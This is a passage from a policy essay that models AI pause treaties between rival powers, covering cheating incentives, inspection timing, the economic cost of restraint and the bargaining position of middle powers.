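Detection also affects whether anyone wants to cheat. In *Part III* of a study on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) model an agreement between two powers. Each gets a payoff of 1 while the agreement lasts. If one breaks it, both race, and the winner gets V while the loser gets 0. If there is a catastrophe, both get 0. Let d be the chance of catastrophe and p the chance that the first power to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. The expected payoff from cheating is then V × (1 − d) × p, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

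| Value of winning (V) | Chance of catastrophe (d) | The agreement is stable if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Quick detection keeps p close to 50 percent between equal rivals, because the other side starts racing almost at once. That is enough to deter cheating in the first three rows, but in the last row each side would cheat even if its rival noticed immediately. With a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, perfect detection prevents cheating only when winning is worth less than about 2.2 times as much as keeping to the deal.

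Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 a reasonable value for V because they think states care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. They say V could be from 2 to 10 if states want unlimited territory and resources. A leader who believes that the winner will rule the world is likely to choose a high value, and inspections can't change that. Aarne and Petrie also concede that most states would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes cheating more attractive than it is in their model.

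The guarantees in the paper's title are tamper-resistant processors attached to AI chips. One version only proves what a chip has done. Another blocks forbidden work, and several governments must digitally sign any change to its rules. A government that found a way around the blocking could use its own chips for forbidden work while its rivals' chips remained restricted. That would raise p and could make the stricter version less stable than the one that only proves what a chip has done.

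The country in the lead is also harder to persuade to sign. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning and V is 1.5, it should sign only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the follower could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader. For China, these might be on trade.

### A pause that gets harder to police

Inspections that work in the first month of a pause may fail in the twentieth. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a three-year pause in which two countries stop improving their AI systems but keep adding chips. One country, the follower, starts six months behind the leader. If it secretly resumed work at once, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Catching up takes longer than six months because 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from learning what the leader has done,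 and there is less left to learn as the gap closes.

Computing power doubles every six months, so a cheat that starts later catches up faster.

| Month in which the follower starts to cheat | Months it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

Inspectors who take ten months to discover a violation would be fast enough if the cheating began at the start, but about six weeks too late if it began in month 12.

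Gan then asks how much inspection the two countries would pay for. In the illustrative payoffs, each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one cheats while the other keeps pausing, the cheat gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country starts racing too and the cheat gets 1. With a chance q of timely discovery, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. This equals 2.5, the payoff from pausing, when q is about 32 percent, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they would miss most attempts. A government that fears being dominated may not be satisfied with a system that a determined cheat could evade 68 percent of the time.

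The less time a follower needs to catch up, the faster inspectors have to work to keep the same odds of detecting a violation, and faster inspection costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement and will not spend more than that on checking compliance. At the inspection cost Gan assumes, the agreement stops being worthwhile once a follower can catch up in less than 6.9 months.

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement holds |
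|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8, after which the pause ends before a cheat could catch up |
| Inspection costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |

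Belief in dominance also shortens the agreement. In the main example, full control is worth 4 to a country and survival is worth 1. If the value of control were 8 and the rest of Gan's formulas stayed the same, inspectors would need a 50 percent chance of discovering a violation in time, and the agreement would last about 11 months instead of 19.

These dates depend on invented payoffs, and Gan does not offer them as forecasts. In the model, a follower that overtook the paused leader would still lose the race, because the leader would restart and reach the final level first. The deadline matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because it lets a country disable a rival's defences.

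Governments could sustain a pause for longer by limiting the supply of chips. For this reason, the MIRI draft lets its council cap yearly chip production. Plan A's pause has to last five years, so the plan would depend heavily on such a cap or on much cheaper inspection.

### What restraint would cost

The largest American technology companies are investing roughly $700 billion in 2026, most of it in data centres for AI. Under a treaty like MIRI's, companies could still sell the use of existing models, so some of that investment would keep its value. If the treaty made half of a year's investment pointless, investors could put that $350 billion elsewhere. They would lose $35 billion a year if AI would have earned them 15 percent a year and other projects earn 5 percent. The immediate shock would be larger, because $350 billion is a little over 1 percent of American national income, though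 much of it pays for imported equipment.

The growth that better models would have brought is probably the greater loss. If restraint cut American growth by one percentage point a year for five years, the country would lose nearly $5 trillion in output over that time. A catastrophe that wiped out five years of output would cost about $155 trillion. On these assumptions, restraint pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by 3 percentage points. If restraint cost $20 trillion, which is closer to the Heritage Foundation's warnings, it would have to lower the chance by 13 points. These calculations leave out the deaths a catastrophe would cause, so they understate the case for restraint to anyone who takes the danger seriously.

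The benefit is much larger in Gan's simulation. A 12-month joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent. But the starting risk is extremely high, and the result assumes that the first country to finish makes the world safe from the other country's system. If that system remains a danger after the first country has finished, the risk is 79 percent even with a 24-month pause.

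Restraint would also save each country the money it spends on racing only because the other does. In Gan's payoffs, each side gains 1.5, of which 0.6 is this saving and the rest is lower risk. A government that doubts the danger could still want the saving, much as rivals in past arms races wanted smaller defence budgets. But AI companies, unlike governments that bought missiles, expect their spending to earn a profit.

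A treaty would make everyone safer, but shareholders would bear much of the cost, so companies would lobby against it unless governments compensated them. Compensation for hardware looks affordable, since 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion at the 2025 price. Compensation for the profits that investors expect from superintelligence would be much harder to afford.

China would lose less from the limits on training, because the MIRI draft allows much of the everyday AI use that Beijing favours, but it would lose more from the ban on chip research.

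### Countries that cannot win

Leaders of countries with no chance of winning the race have mostly asked for a share of the technology rather than a limit on it, even though, by the logic of insurance, they should want a limit most. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said the race was far from over and announced a plan to raise €200 billion for European AI. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, who co-chaired the summit, said that governing AI also meant giving everyone access, especially in the Global South. That May, the United Arab Emirates agreed with Trump to host an enormous data centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

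Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, came closer to expressing the fear of dominance. In Davos in January 2026, he said Canada was working on AI with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between dominant powers and giant technology companies. He proposed that middle powers build up their own strength together, but did not ask anyone to stop developing AI.

These leaders may think a country can prosper by using AI that others invent. They may also see no point in asking for a limit that Washington would refuse. Either way, the claim that AI brings dominance has so far led both middle powers and Russia to seek national AI more than a treaty.

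The United Nations offers governments a place to talk. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises evidence but does not prescribe policy or cover military AI. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Neither body can impose restrictions. But in every model above, the case for an agreement depends on how likely governments think a catastrophe is, and China and smaller countries would find an estimate of that risk easier to trust from the panel than from an American company.

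Some middle powers have more leverage than their own AI capabilities suggest. The Dutch company ASML makes chip-making machines, and South Korean companies make much of the special memory that AI chips need. A coalition could ban superintelligence projects among its members and refuse to supply any country that ran one. Cutting off supplies would slow the building of new chip factories, but the chips already in American and Chinese data centres would keep working. The Netherlands and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defence, so joining would be a serious risk for them.

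The two leading powers need these countries as well. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years. But their draft gives other members little say. The executive council can amend the treaty by itself, and countries outside the council can only make suggestions. India would be signing a treaty that the United States and China could then amend without its consent. The council can admit more members, and a few large middle powers may insist on seats before they sign.

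### Offers in return for restraint

Leaders could offer other countries chips, the use of models or money in return for restraint. A country that has chips in its own buildings can keep using them if relations worsen, unless Washington or Beijing stops them from abroad with the off switch in Plan A. Chips also go out of date within a few years. Access to a model over the internet is cheaper to provide and even easier to withdraw.

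Aarne and Petrie describe a way to make shared access more reliable. A leading country could put an encrypted copy of its model on another country's secure chips. The recipient could use the model in private but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the sender could not take it back. This would ease the commitment problem, because the recipient gets something lasting before the balance of power shifts. However, the arrangement covers only that model, so the leading country could keep the next one for itself. A rule that chips must not run a new model until others have received it would prevent this, but Aarne and Petrie think this would be difficult without a third party that everyone trusts.

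A share of the revenue would be simple to promise. If AI companies earned $1 trillion a year and paid 2 percent into a fund for 100 countries, each country would get an average of $200 million a year. That would matter to Malawi but hardly to India. The companies' governments could also stop the payments once they no longer needed the recipients' cooperation.

The leaders could offer each other something more valuable. Aarne and Petrie suggest a mutual veto over new frontier training, or a single international project that does all such work. Harack and colleagues think governments could verify a joint project even today, because members can see its work from inside. Governments would still need to check that nobody was running a secret second project.

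Current offers from Washington and Beijing, including those China makes through the World AI Cooperation Organization, are meant to win customers, and they require very little restraint. American conditions on chip sales are mainly meant to keep the chips from China and do not limit what buyers may build for themselves.

The contest for customers could undercut a common regime. Suppose membership is worth 5 to a middle power and a separate deal with one of the two leaders is worth 6. If most countries take separate deals, the race goes on and each of them loses 3 to its dangers, which leaves it with 3 instead of 5.

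| | Most others join the regime | Most others take separate deals |
|---|---|---|
| This country joins | 5 | 2 |
| This country takes a separate deal | 6 | 3 |

By bidding against each other, the two leaders create a prisoner's dilemma among the middle powers. Each middle power does better with a separate deal whatever the others do, so they all end up with 3 when they could have had 5.

They could end it by making the separate deals worse, as the MIRI draft does by denying chips to countries outside the treaty. But each would have to turn away customers it is now trying to win. Washington would have to refuse chips to a friendly Gulf state that didn't join, and trust Beijing not to sell that state Chinese ones.
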